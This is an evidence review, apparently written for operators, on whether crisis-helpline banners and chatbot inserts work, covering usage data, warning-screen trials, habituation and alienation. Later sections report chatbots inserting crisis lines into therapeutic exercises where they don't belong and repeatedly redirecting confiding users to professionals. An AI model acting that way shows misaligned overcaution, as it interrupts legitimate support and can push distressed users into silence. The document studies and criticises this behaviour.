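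Operators also need to recheck the services they list, because opening hours and options can vary or change. 988 is open 24 hours a day, but a Lebanese helpline in Spahn and colleagues' review was open for 18.5. In July 2025, 988 closed its option for LGBTQ+ young people, which had been taking about 8% of all contacts. The option was running again by October 2026, according to *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support* (Gebbia, 2026). A banner that told young people to press 3 for this option would have been wrong while it was closed.

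Operators also know little about helpline quality in most countries. All seven studies of text-based help in Spahn and colleagues' review came from Canada, the United States or the Netherlands. Operators can use a directory of helplines in 170 countries to confirm that a service exists, but few of those services are likely to have published evidence that they work.

### How often emergency services come without consent

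Crisis lines usually send emergency services only when someone is in immediate danger and the counsellor can't agree on a safer plan with them. Koko told its users that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases, and Scientific American cites a 2024 white paper that also found that involuntary rescues are rare.

Counsellors send emergency services without the caller's cooperation much more often when the caller is in the most danger. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide*, studied 491 calls in which the counsellor believed the caller was at imminent risk. Counsellors did this in 24.6% of those calls. A message that says this is rare is accurate for most readers, but a person who is about to act could reasonably feel misled by it. It would be more honest to add when a counsellor might send help.

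We also know little about how these callers feel afterwards, because the 2025 interviews left out people who needed emergency services.

### How many people in crisis use 988

The last section's estimate that about 13% of American adults in a mental health crisis contact 988 is based on a small number of people in crisis. *Mental health crises and help-seeking among US adults in 2024-2025* (Anderson, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,916 adults, and its published rates imply that about 170 had a crisis and about 20 of those contacted 988. The true share could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier national figures in which 6% of people in serious distress had used the lifeline.

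Far more people say that they would use it. In *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, 71.5% of 1,894 respondents were willing to, although 87.1% had some concern about it. Only 22.2% had heard of 988, so a banner could help by telling people that it exists. (The survey deliberately included extra people from racial minorities, so these aren't national rates.)

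Chatbots may already reach more of these people than 988 does. For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 adults under 50 from an online panel. In a typical week, 35.3% used AI tools for their mental health at least once. Far more respondents named AI than 988 as a usual source of support.

### How much good one contact is likely to do

The invented example in the first section assumed that the helpline helped half of the people who got an answer. About half of suicidal chat and text users felt less suicidal afterwards, but some would have improved anyway, so 50% is probably too high for that outcome. A contact can also help in other ways, for example by making someone feel less alone.

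The effect on deaths is much smaller and less certain. 988 received an average of about 135,000 more contacts a month than in July 2022, or roughly 4 million more over the 30 months that Patel and colleagues studied. If those extra contacts prevented all 4,372 deaths, they prevented about one for every 900 contacts. If they account for only the part of the fall in deaths associated with growth in calls, they prevented one for every 5,000 or more. They may also have prevented none, since neither calculation rules out other causes of the fall.

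In the invented example, 100,000 displays led to 400 answered contacts. If the helpline prevents one death per 900 answered contacts, the banner would prevent one for about every 225,000 displays. If it prevents one per 5,000, that rises to 1.25 million displays. Either effect could justify a banner that costs almost nothing to show, but both are far too small for an operator to detect by counting deaths among its own users.

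## Learn from warning screens on platforms

Nobody seems to have randomly compared a helpline box with no box, but researchers have tested other warnings this way, such as screens over upsetting images and pop-ups on gambling sites. Some of these warnings changed what people did, and others had no measurable effect. Their differences suggest what an operator can expect from a crisis message.

A warning can prepare people for what they're about to see, deter them from doing something, or redirect them to help or to a better source. Operators need to know which of these they want, because a warning screen over self-harm posts could be meant to do any of them, and each has a different measure of success. If everyone continues past the screen, it has failed as a deterrent, but it may still have prepared people well if they feel less upset by what they see.

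### Preparing the viewer

A trigger warning tells people that something they're about to read or watch may remind them of a bad experience. Supporters say the warning lets people brace themselves or stay away. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the experiments that tested this. Only 12 reports met its criteria.

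On average, the warnings didn't change how people felt about the material once they saw it, or how much they learned from it. But they reliably made people feel worse while they waited to see it. In some studies the warnings didn't affect whether people looked, and under certain conditions they made people more likely to look. Bridgland and her co-authors advise against using trigger warnings as a mental health tool.

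That advice fits the average results, but the evidence has gaps that matter for crisis messages. Earlier studies focused on trauma and post-traumatic stress, and Bridgland told the Association for Psychological Science that she still wanted to study people with depression and eating disorders. Researchers have also defined and tested warnings in such different ways that their results are hard to compare, as the mental health research blog The Mental Elf points out.

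Instagram's sensitive-content screens are closer to what a platform might put over self-harm posts. They blur the image and add a warning, and the user can choose to uncover it. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi asked Instagram users what they would do, and about 80% said they would uncover the image. People behaved similarly when they had a real choice. In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) put a series of screened images in a mock Instagram feed. About 85% of people uncovered the first, and 52.7% uncovered every one.

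*Beyond the blur*, a thesis from the same research group, found that most people with higher levels of depression also uncovered the first image they came to, even though the screens are supposed to help vulnerable users in particular. In a diary study outside the laboratory, 261 people aged 17 to 25 recorded for a week how they responded to the trigger warnings they came across, and about 90% said they had opened the content, mostly out of curiosity (Futurism's *Trigger Warning Have a Weird Effect on People, New Paper Finds*). Those with post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to stay away than anyone else, although that doesn't mean they look more often than other people.

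The screens don't seem to soften the experience either. In the second of three studies in *A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023), seeing the screens without the images behind them made people feel worse. In the third, people reacted about as badly to an upsetting image whether or not a screen came first. PsyPost's *Instagram’s content warning screens may increase anxiety, study finds* notes that most participants were ordinary Instagram users, so the results may not hold for people with a specific mental health problem.

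A more informative screen may work better. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* reports that people view negative images less often when the screen describes what is behind it. This fits the idea that people uncover images partly to find out what they're missing. In the paper's first experiment, screens with a brief description caused no more anxiety than screens without one.

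Most people will therefore probably tap through a screen that a platform puts over self-harm posts, including many of the people the platform is worried about. The screen might still be a good place for a helpline number, since everyone has to look at it, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Deterring an act

Warnings have a better record when they try to stop people from doing something illegal. Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, describe a trial with a decoy website that offered men aged 18 to 32 free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. When someone tried to visit, the researchers randomly either sent him straight to the entry page or first showed him a warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal.

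Of the 528 men, 60% of those who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw a written warning and 38% of those who saw a written warning with an animation. The written warning turned away about one in six of the men who saw it, or more than a quarter of those who would otherwise have tried to enter. If the three groups were about the same size, chance could easily explain the gap between 43% and 38%, so the trial doesn't show that the animation helped.

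An earlier trial, *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2022), used another decoy site and randomly assigned 419 people to see no warning or one of four warnings. The warnings mentioned harm to the viewer, harm to victims, that police could trace visitors, or that the material might be illegal. Each group had only 65 to 100 people, too few to rank the four warnings unless their effects differed greatly. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime prevention research, rates this kind of warning as effective based on both trials.

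These trials have a strength that most studies in this field lack, because they recorded what people did when they believed the website was real. But they recorded it on only one site, so they can't show whether a man who turned back lost interest or went to another site that had no warning.

### Fewer searches on one site

The same problem affects a much larger project. In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the United Kingdom whose searches suggested an interest in sexual images of children. In March 2022, it added a simple chatbot called reThink. Both referred people to Stop It Now, an anonymous service for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour. University of Tasmania researchers and colleagues evaluated the project in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard et al., 2024).

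The share of searches that triggered the warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021, when users saw only the warning, to 0.080% a year later, when the chatbot had been added. In July 2023 the operators switched the chatbot off for about four weeks, and the share was 0.088%.

You would expect that pattern if the chatbot deterred some people. However, the operators had also changed the warning's wording twice in the two months before they switched the chatbot off. After they switched it back on, the rate didn't differ significantly from that in the original period with no chatbot, although the researchers had only four weeks of data by then. They also had no data from before the warning began, so they couldn't measure the warning's own effect.

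Scanlan and colleagues also note that almost 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one, which they call "desistance". But those sessions contained about 25 searches on average, and some of the terms that triggered the warning were ambiguous. Many people might have made only one such search even if no warning had appeared. Without a holdout, nobody can tell how many of them the warning stopped. WIRED's title, *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*, therefore claims far more than the data can support. The project displayed 4.4 million warnings, but one person could see several, and some people who saw a warning may not have stopped because of it.

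Even if searches on Pornhub really fell, offending may not have fallen. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have concluded from the warning that the site didn't have what they wanted and looked for it elsewhere. Measuring offending would require following people across sites, which is difficult and raises serious privacy problems.

The project did much less to redirect people. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times.

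| Step | Number | Displays for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot for more information or services | 1,656 | about 1,700 |
| Clicked through to the Stop It Now website | 490 | about 5,700 |
| Contacts with the helpline linked to the project | 68 | about 41,000 |

The last figure is probably too low, because the helpline could count only people who mentioned the warning or the chatbot. Many displays were also repeats for the same people, and requests for information declined over time. Even so, the American search ads described earlier produced about one call for every 163 displays. The two groups wanted very different things, so the ads weren't necessarily better. But the gap shows that a warning can coincide with a large change in searches and still lead very few people to help.

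Some of those who did contact the helpline wanted help to change. Others were panicking because they thought someone had reported them to the police, and some were angry and wanted the helpline to remove the warning.

### Redirecting people to a better source

Warnings about disinformation offer the clearest comparison between a message people can ignore and one they can't. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, asked 40 students to look up facts on Google. Each student could use either of two named websites. For half of the students, the researchers put a small label beside the search result for the first website. The other half got a full-screen warning after they clicked on that result. Each student encountered two warnings, so there were 40 encounters of each kind.

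Students continued to the flagged site in 33 of the 40 encounters with the label and in 18 of the 40 with the full-screen warning. The label failed mostly because students missed it. In interviews, 13 of the 20 students who had been shown labels said they weren't aware of seeing a disinformation warning. All 20 students in the other group noticed the full-screen warning, though seven thought it was about a virus or some other danger and left without reading it.

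In a second experiment, 238 online workers searched for facts and saw full-screen warnings in eight designs. They turned back 84% of the time. The better-known result is that they visited another source in 86% of searches with a warning and 19% of searches without one. That comparison exaggerates the effect. Without a warning, people had to open two articles to count as visiting another source. People who turned back from a warning counted once they opened a different article, which they had to do to answer the question.

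The wording of the warning had little effect on whether people looked elsewhere. One design said only that the website was dangerous, and people who saw it misunderstood the danger, but they looked elsewhere about as often as people whose warning explained the problem clearly. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that much of the warnings' effect came from friction, meaning that picking another result was easier than dealing with the warning, though they didn't test this directly. People who turn back for that reason don't learn much about the danger.

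### Gambling messages

If friction always worked, gambling pop-ups should work too, but the better the test, the less they seem to do.

Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues' *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (2025) had 4,532 British gamblers bet imaginary money on a simulated gambling site. The researchers then asked how likely they were to take six protective steps, such as setting a spending limit. On average, 21.1% of people who saw no message said they were likely to take each step, compared with 24.5% of those who saw a message presenting safer gambling as something for everyone.

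The increase came from people who had no signs of a gambling problem. Among those at some risk, the rate was 32.7% without a message and 32.4% with that message, and none of the trial's three messages made a significant difference. So an average can rise even if the people who most need the message don't respond to it.

The messages did have one effect on behaviour. Judging from the published numbers, about 8% of people who saw no message closed the site without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw one. But these people had come to answer a survey and couldn't win anything, so they lost nothing by leaving. People who saw a message and still played bet about as much as those who saw none.

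*Evaluation of the 'take time to think' safer gambling message* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) tested the industry's slogan on 2,278 online gamblers, who were each given £5 to keep or bet on roulette. Some saw the slogan on the screen throughout, some also had to close a pop-up of it before they could play, and a control group saw no slogan. Neither version had a clear effect on how much people bet, how fast they played or how many times they spun the wheel. In every group, between 2.5% and 2.9% of people asked to open a gambling support website. The trial could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points in the share of their money that people bet, but it was large enough to make a big effect unlikely.

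The most realistic test took place on two Danish gambling sites. *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, 2023) reports on 14,153 players whom the sites randomly assigned to one of several messages or to none for five to eight weeks. One pop-up interrupted players after every hour of continuous play, showed how much they had won or lost, and offered a button to log out. Another told very active players that they gambled more than average and suggested a self-assessment. No message significantly affected how much people bet, how long they played or how many bets they placed, even among the heaviest players.

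Stronger interventions can work. Newall and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which making players wait at least 60 seconds between spins cut the share of their money they bet by about 4.6 percentage points. A pop-up that someone can close in a second interrupts them much less.

### What separates the warnings that worked

Three features of a warning might explain why these results differ: it interrupts people, it names a specific consequence, and it leaves them an easy alternative. The table compares the first and third features.

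| Warning | Has to be dismissed | Another way to get what the person came for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen disinformation warning (online workers) | Yes | Yes, another search result | 84% turned back |
| Disinformation label (students) | No | Yes, another search result | 18% avoided the flagged site |
| Warning before a decoy website | Yes | Yes, other websites | Attempts to enter fell from 60% to 43% or 38% |
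| Screen over an upsetting image | Yes | No, the person wants to see that image | About 15% left the first image covered |
| Danish gambling pop-ups | Most of them | No, the person wants to gamble | No significant change |

Interruption seems necessary in some settings, because people can't respond to a label they haven't noticed. But it clearly isn't enough, since people also had to get past the Instagram screens and most of the gambling pop-ups.

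The evidence that warnings work better when they name a specific consequence is limited. The legal warnings named one and worked, but neither decoy trial included a vague warning for comparison. The Danish pop-up showed players their exact losses and had no clear effect, and the vaguest disinformation warning worked as well as the others. Naming a consequence may help only if the person fears it and hasn't already accepted it.

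The best explanation for these results is that warnings change what people do when they offer an easy alternative that still gives people what they came for. Someone looking up a fact doesn't much care which website has it. Gamblers on the Danish sites could log out just as easily, but they didn't want to. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the studies differ in many other ways. A good test would keep the warning the same and vary only what the second button offers.

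### Why deterrence is the wrong model for someone in distress

A deterrent succeeds when people stop. But fewer searches about suicide can be a bad sign, as noted earlier, and someone who stops mentioning suicide to a chatbot may only have decided to keep it to themselves. An operator using reThink's measure would count both as successes. Someone in distress also hasn't done anything wrong, so there is nothing to punish or expose. Each of the three features needs to change to be useful in a crisis message.

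The findings on interrupting people with warnings partly apply to crisis resources. Like the disinformation label, a helpline box above search results is easy to miss, and a full screen would almost certainly get more people to notice the number. But people often turn back when they see a full-screen warning. That is probably good if it keeps them away from a page that encourages suicide, but interrupting someone who is describing suicidal thoughts to a chatbot could end the only conversation they're having about them. An operator could reasonably put a full screen in front of harmful content and show the number inside the conversation when someone is confiding in a chatbot.

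Crisis messages shouldn't borrow any threat of consequences from warning screens. Many of Koko's reluctant users didn't want the police called, and a message that sounds like a legal warning could make that worry worse. In a quasi-experiment by Moneva, even people at risk of committing cybercrime engaged more with ads that had a social message than with deterrent ones. The specificity of warning screens might be worth keeping. Instagram-style screens briefly describe what is behind them before people decide whether to continue, and a crisis message could similarly explain what happens on a call.

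The easy alternative is the most promising of the three, but a phone number often isn't an easy alternative. Someone who opened a chatbot at night because they wanted to write to somebody may not see a phone call as a substitute. A text conversation with a counsellor in the same window is much closer to what they wanted, and a short exercise they can start immediately may be too. The reThink chatbot could only send people to a separate website or helpline, and Scanlan and colleagues recommended letting users move directly from it to a live chat with a person. They also noticed that people used the chatbot most at around 10 pm, when the helpline was closed.

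## Watch for habituation: what repetition does to a warning

Many of the studies in the last section tested a warning on a single occasion. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could see the same crisis insert dozens of times and respond less each time. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens with crisis messages. The best evidence comes from computer security and medicine, where people see the same warnings repeatedly.

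### Habituation and three things that look like it

Habituation is involuntary, so people can habituate to a warning without deciding that it is wrong. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as one of the simplest forms of learning, found even in single-celled organisms. People's response partly recovers if they don't see the warning for a while.

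People may also ignore a message because they never noticed it. This can happen when it sits where they expect an advertisement (known as banner blindness). Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, cite an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants looked at the browser's padlock icon while browsing normally.

People may also notice a message and reasonably ignore it because it has been wrong before. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) calls this the false alarm effect. Or they may get more messages at once than they can handle, which *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) calls cognitive overload.

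| Explanation | When people respond less | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | As the same message repeats, even if it is always right | A break, or a new appearance |
| Never noticing | From the first display | A more prominent position |
| False alarms | After the message has been wrong | A more accurate trigger |
| Overload | When many messages compete, even new ones | Fewer messages |

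An operator that sees only a falling click rate can't tell which of these caused it, and may choose the wrong remedy. For example, changing the banner's colour won't do much for a novelist who has worked out that it appears whenever a character is suicidal.

A falling response isn't always bad, either. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) deals with people who repeatedly get advice from an algorithm. It divides the effect of the advice at time t into two parts:

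τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Here δₜ is the immediate effect without earlier exposure, and Δₜ is the change from repeated exposure. Δₜ can be nonzero because people have learned when the algorithm is wrong. Similarly, clicks on a crisis message could fall because people who don't need it have learned to dismiss it, while people in crisis respond as much as before. An operator would have to measure the two groups separately to find out whether this is happening.

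### Brain scans and eye tracking

In a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, activity in visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning and kept falling after that. The same group then did a longer study to see whether a night's rest would undo the drop.

Vance and colleagues showed 15 people in a scanner 260 images a day for five days in a row, each for three seconds. Twenty security warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another 20 appeared just as often but looked different each time, with a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow. The researchers also mixed in new pictures of ordinary software every day to separate habituation from tiredness.

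They counted fixations, the brief pauses the eye makes as it examines something. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.31 with each repeat of an unchanged warning and by about 0.20 with each repeat of a varied one. Varying the appearance therefore slowed the decline by about a third but didn't stop it.

Fixations on a warning fell by about 0.76 over its four appearances in a day. People regained 0.37 fixations on average overnight, or roughly half of the loss. The recovery seemed to shrink as the week went on, and it was no greater for the varied warnings.

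These results measure how much people look at a warning, and looking less doesn't mean ignoring it. People need fewer glances at a warning they already remember, and they may still follow it.

### Three weeks of app warnings

To find out whether people also stop acting on warnings, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told students that somebody else ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, each student had to choose, install and rank three apps. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Students had instructions not to install any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting the user's photos.

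The analysis covers 102 students, who saw about five warnings a day. Around a third of the warnings included a risky permission. A randomly chosen group always saw the same warning design. For the others, the warning switched at random among 16 designs, and the set in use changed every few days.

| | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance | 87% | 55% |
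| Varied appearance | 87% | 76% |

The odds that a student rejected a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day as without a break. This estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero.

The students who installed risky apps suffered no harm, so some of the decline may be a false alarm effect. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the group with varied warnings also suffered no harm and kept rejecting most risky apps. This is good reason to think appearance matters, though false alarms could still explain part of the decline in both groups. The analysis also leaves out 32 of the 134 students who started, because they dropped out early.

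An operator could use the idea without copying the designs. A jiggling red box might get a distressed person's attention but also frighten them. Varying the wording or picture seems safer, but nobody has tested whether it would slow habituation to a crisis message.

### Browser warnings that people heed

Repetition doesn't make every warning useless. Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The table shows how often people clicked past the warning to the website.

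| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may steal passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Better designs have since raised the share of people who heed browser warnings, according to *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018).

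The first two kinds of warning were almost always right. The third was often a false alarm, because a badly configured website can trigger it without any attack. This fits the idea that people learn which warnings to trust, although the warnings differed in other ways too. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues likewise found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that whether people heeded Chrome's warnings about harmful software depended on their browsing history.

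Chrome's identity warnings also offer some evidence of habituation. People clicked past the most common error 82% of the time and a rarer one 57% of the time, and they clicked past the common one faster. But the common error tends to occur on every visit to an affected site, so many of those clicks may have come from people returning to a site they had already decided to trust.

Repeat visits can distort the click-through rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Akhawe and Felt imagine a woman who gets warnings about two sites. She leaves the first but visits the second nine times. If her browser saves her decision about the second site, she sees two warnings in total and clicks past half of them. If it doesn't, she sees ten and clicks past 90%. A crisis banner's dismissal rate would rise in the same way if a few people saw the banner constantly and always closed it, so an operator should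 count people and look at first displays separately from later ones.

Weinberger and Felt later tested how long Chrome should remember such a decision. They randomly assigned users to different periods and recorded about 1.6 million warnings.

| How long Chrome remembered | People heeded the warning | People who had ignored it before heeded it this time |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56% | 16% |
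| One week | 70% | 21% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

They attribute the higher rates to fewer unnecessary warnings, and Chrome adopted the one-week policy. Some of the increase must come from the distortion just described, because a longer memory removes warnings that the same people would have ignored again. So the experiment doesn't show how much more attentive people became.

The last column roughly measures how often people changed their minds, which is why a crisis message shouldn't copy the one-week policy directly. A safe website will probably still be safe a few days later, but someone who had no use for a helpline on Monday may be suicidal by Thursday.

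### Alert fatigue in medicine

Doctors' software displays reminders and drug warnings, and doctors dismiss most of them. The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", but people use this term for both habituation and overload. Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the two using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders between 2010 and mid-2013. A typical reminder was that a patient was due for a vaccine or a test.

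Clinicians who got more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. For each additional reminder per visit, acceptance was 30% lower (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

If habituation were the cause, a new reminder would work best at first and then become less effective. Only one of the six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues could follow showed that pattern. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and its decline probably came from patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The results therefore fit overload and uninformative repeats better than habituation.

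However, six reminders aren't many, and these clinicians already received thousands a year, so they may have been used to reminders before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Since nobody randomised how many reminders each clinician got, those with more reminders may have had more complicated patients or differed in other ways.

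A randomised trial they cite avoids the last problem. Researchers sent public health messages by email, fax or text, and the odds that people remembered the content fell by 41% with each additional message per week.

Newer studies mostly find that large numbers of alerts cause problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that monitor hospital patients, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and some staff deliberately turned the alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant than nurses who got fewer than 10, though the finding relied partly on the nurses' own accounts.

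Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record to do something else. Crisis messages also usually appear while a person is doing something else, either searching or having a conversation.

### What is known about crisis messages

No published study seems to have randomly varied how often people see a crisis message on a platform or in a chatbot. Requests for information from Pornhub's reThink chatbot declined over time, which is consistent with habituation, but the people most interested in help may have asked early.

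The closest evidence comes from ResourceBot, which appeared repeatedly to people with suicidal thoughts. Coppersmith and colleagues suspected that its unchanging text led to habituation, but people skipped its opening question in 54% of first encounters and only about 24% of later ones. Habituation would predict the opposite. (People who came back to it may have been those who minded it least.)

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of message, a small label under each chatbot reply that users could click to read about problems such as flattery or overconfidence. The researchers gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that added these labels for two weeks. Nearly all of them said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used chatbots. Two weeks is too short to show whether the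 attention would last.

Researchers may already have better data. Coppersmith and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies that monitored people's suicidal thoughts digitally, and about half of them used automated notifications, such as pop-ups with crisis resources. If the researchers logged each notification and what the person did next, they could check whether people responded less as the notifications repeated, without recruiting anyone new.

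Until someone does this, it is hard to know how far the results on security warnings apply. Repetition might do less damage to crisis messages, because people only need to learn a phone number once, while a security warning has to work every time it appears. People may stop looking at the banner because they know what it says, and they could still remember the number in a crisis. Repetition could even help at first, since many Americans have never heard of 988.

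The second reason is that people usually can't tell whether a browser warning is right, but they know more about how they feel. Someone who saw a banner last month while writing a story has little reason to doubt that the helpline is real or useful today. But people who already doubt that their problems are serious enough, as many did in the Dutch helpline trial, may be even less likely to think the banner is meant for them after seeing it many times when nothing was wrong.

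A short gap between displays, such as the two hours between Claude's banners, probably isn't enough to prevent habituation. In the eye-tracking study, attention had only partly recovered by the next day.

### An example with 20 conversations

Suppose a user gets the same insert in 20 conversations. In the first 19 they are working on a crime novel, and in the last one they are suicidal. Assume that they have a 50% chance of reading the insert the first time, and that each display reduces the odds of reading the next one by a fixed percentage, d. (The odds are the chance of reading it divided by the chance of not reading it, so a 50% chance means odds of 1.) After n earlier displays:

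odds of reading = starting odds × (1 − d)ⁿ

The table uses two values for d. The first, 2.7%, is Vance and colleagues' estimate for app warnings that always looked the same. The second, 10%, is invented to show what faster habituation would do. The tighter trigger is also invented. It shows the insert in only 4 of the 19 conversations about the novel.

| Fall in odds per display | Chance of reading it in the crisis, loose trigger | Chance of reading it in the crisis, tighter trigger |
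|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 37% | 47% |
| 10% | 12% | 40% |

The loose trigger reduces the chance from 50% to 37% if people habituate slowly, so most of their attention remains. If they habituate quickly, the chance falls to 12%, and the tighter trigger more than triples it.

The example is pessimistic partly because it puts the crisis in the last of the 20 conversations. If the crisis were equally likely to come in any of them, the average chance with the loose trigger and fast habituation would be 28%. The example also ignores recovery from habituation, which could be large if the conversations are weeks apart.

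But this calculation is optimistic about the tighter trigger, because it assumes that the trigger still fires in the crisis, and tighter triggers usually miss more people. If the loose trigger caught every crisis, the tighter one would have to catch at least 79% of them under slow habituation, but only 30% under fast habituation, for the insert to be read as often. An operator therefore can't tell whether tightening its trigger would help without measuring how quickly its own users stop reading the message.

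## Watch for alienation: when the message reads as rejection

An alienated person reads the crisis message and feels dismissed, judged or handed off, whereas someone who has habituated to it barely takes it in. Alienation could be worse than not reading the message, because the person may end the conversation, keep quiet about suicide next time, or become less willing to try a helpline. Most of the evidence is about chatbots, since people confide in them in a way they don't with search engines.

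### Why a helpline number can feel like a dismissal

The simplest explanation is that the person wanted someone to listen and got a referral. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most said that safety messages, such as scripted warnings and referrals to professionals, had disrupted what otherwise felt like a sanctuary. One 18-year-old said it was as if you had "lost your last chance to talk to people".

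A message may also alienate readers who can tell it wasn't written for them. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues interviewed a user who had learned to spot boilerplate in otherwise personal replies. She preferred a blunt refusal because the boilerplate spoiled the voice she relied on for support. A scripted reply can also ignore what the person has just said. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), a social worker testing the mental health app Wysa told it about being abused, and it suggested a grounding exercise.

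A little experimental evidence suggests that people respond better to messages they identify with. *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (2021) describes a randomised trial in which the prevention videos seemed to reduce suicidal thoughts partly because viewers identified with them. But the estimate for this part of the effect was barely above zero, and the researchers randomised the videos, not how much viewers identified with them.

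A message can also imply judgement. Most studies in the review *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief* (2025) linked suicide-related stigma to less help-seeking, and people described staying silent because they feared how others would react. A warning that appears right after someone admits to suicidal thoughts can feel like the reaction they feared.

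*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that linguists treat any refusal as a threat to the other person, because it rejects what they hoped for, which can hurt their self-image, and limits what they can do. The paper tested 16 models, and most justified their refusals on moral grounds instead of citing a rule or a technical limit. The prompts were harmful requests, so the result may not apply to someone who only describes their feelings. But a suicidal person who asks for something dangerous could get the same moral tone.

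Better wording may not completely remove the feeling of being judged. TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* reports an experiment in which nearly 2,000 people read the same messages from a therapist to a depressed client. Those who believed a chatbot had written the messages were more likely to find them judgmental.

Some users also realise that the system is checking what they write. One man told Tang and colleagues that he was chatting about how alcohol affected him as he got older when the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He then wondered what the company would do with the information. Another user, whom Siddals and colleagues interviewed, started avoiding certain topics after a system flagged his message. This is a serious problem because detection depends on people writing what they feel, and if a false alarm leads someone to censor themselves,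 a later crisis is harder to detect.

False alarms can also interrupt something useful. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for trauma, patients revisit a memory to learn that they can survive the distress without anyone soothing them. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) counts 274 cases in which models inserted crisis lines or emergency services into therapeutic exercises where they didn't belong. Gemini accounted for 139 of these cases and Claude Sonnet for 2, so the problem seems avoidable. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, an anonymous post on OpenAI's forum, a user similarly complains of getting hotline prompts while writing about their own life. (One complaint can't show how common this is.)

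Finally, the message may name a service the person has already tried or is afraid of. A woman in the Czech Republic told Siddals and colleagues that she had written to a chatbot because her local crisis line hadn't helped. The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional. One user in Tang and colleagues' study avoided 988 because it had once checked her location and she thought a call could bring the police, a fear many of Koko's users shared.

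### Reactance and help negation

Reactance is the urge to resist when people feel someone is limiting their freedom to choose. If a chatbot keeps telling a user to call a number, the user may refuse partly because of the pressure. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) describe help negation, the tendency of people with more severe symptoms to be less willing to seek help.

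If reactance causes a refusal, the message itself put the person off, and gentler wording that leaves them a choice should work better. If help negation is the cause, the person might have refused any wording, and would have avoided helplines even without seeing the message. An operator that sees its most distressed users refuse the most could easily blame the banner for a reluctance they already had.

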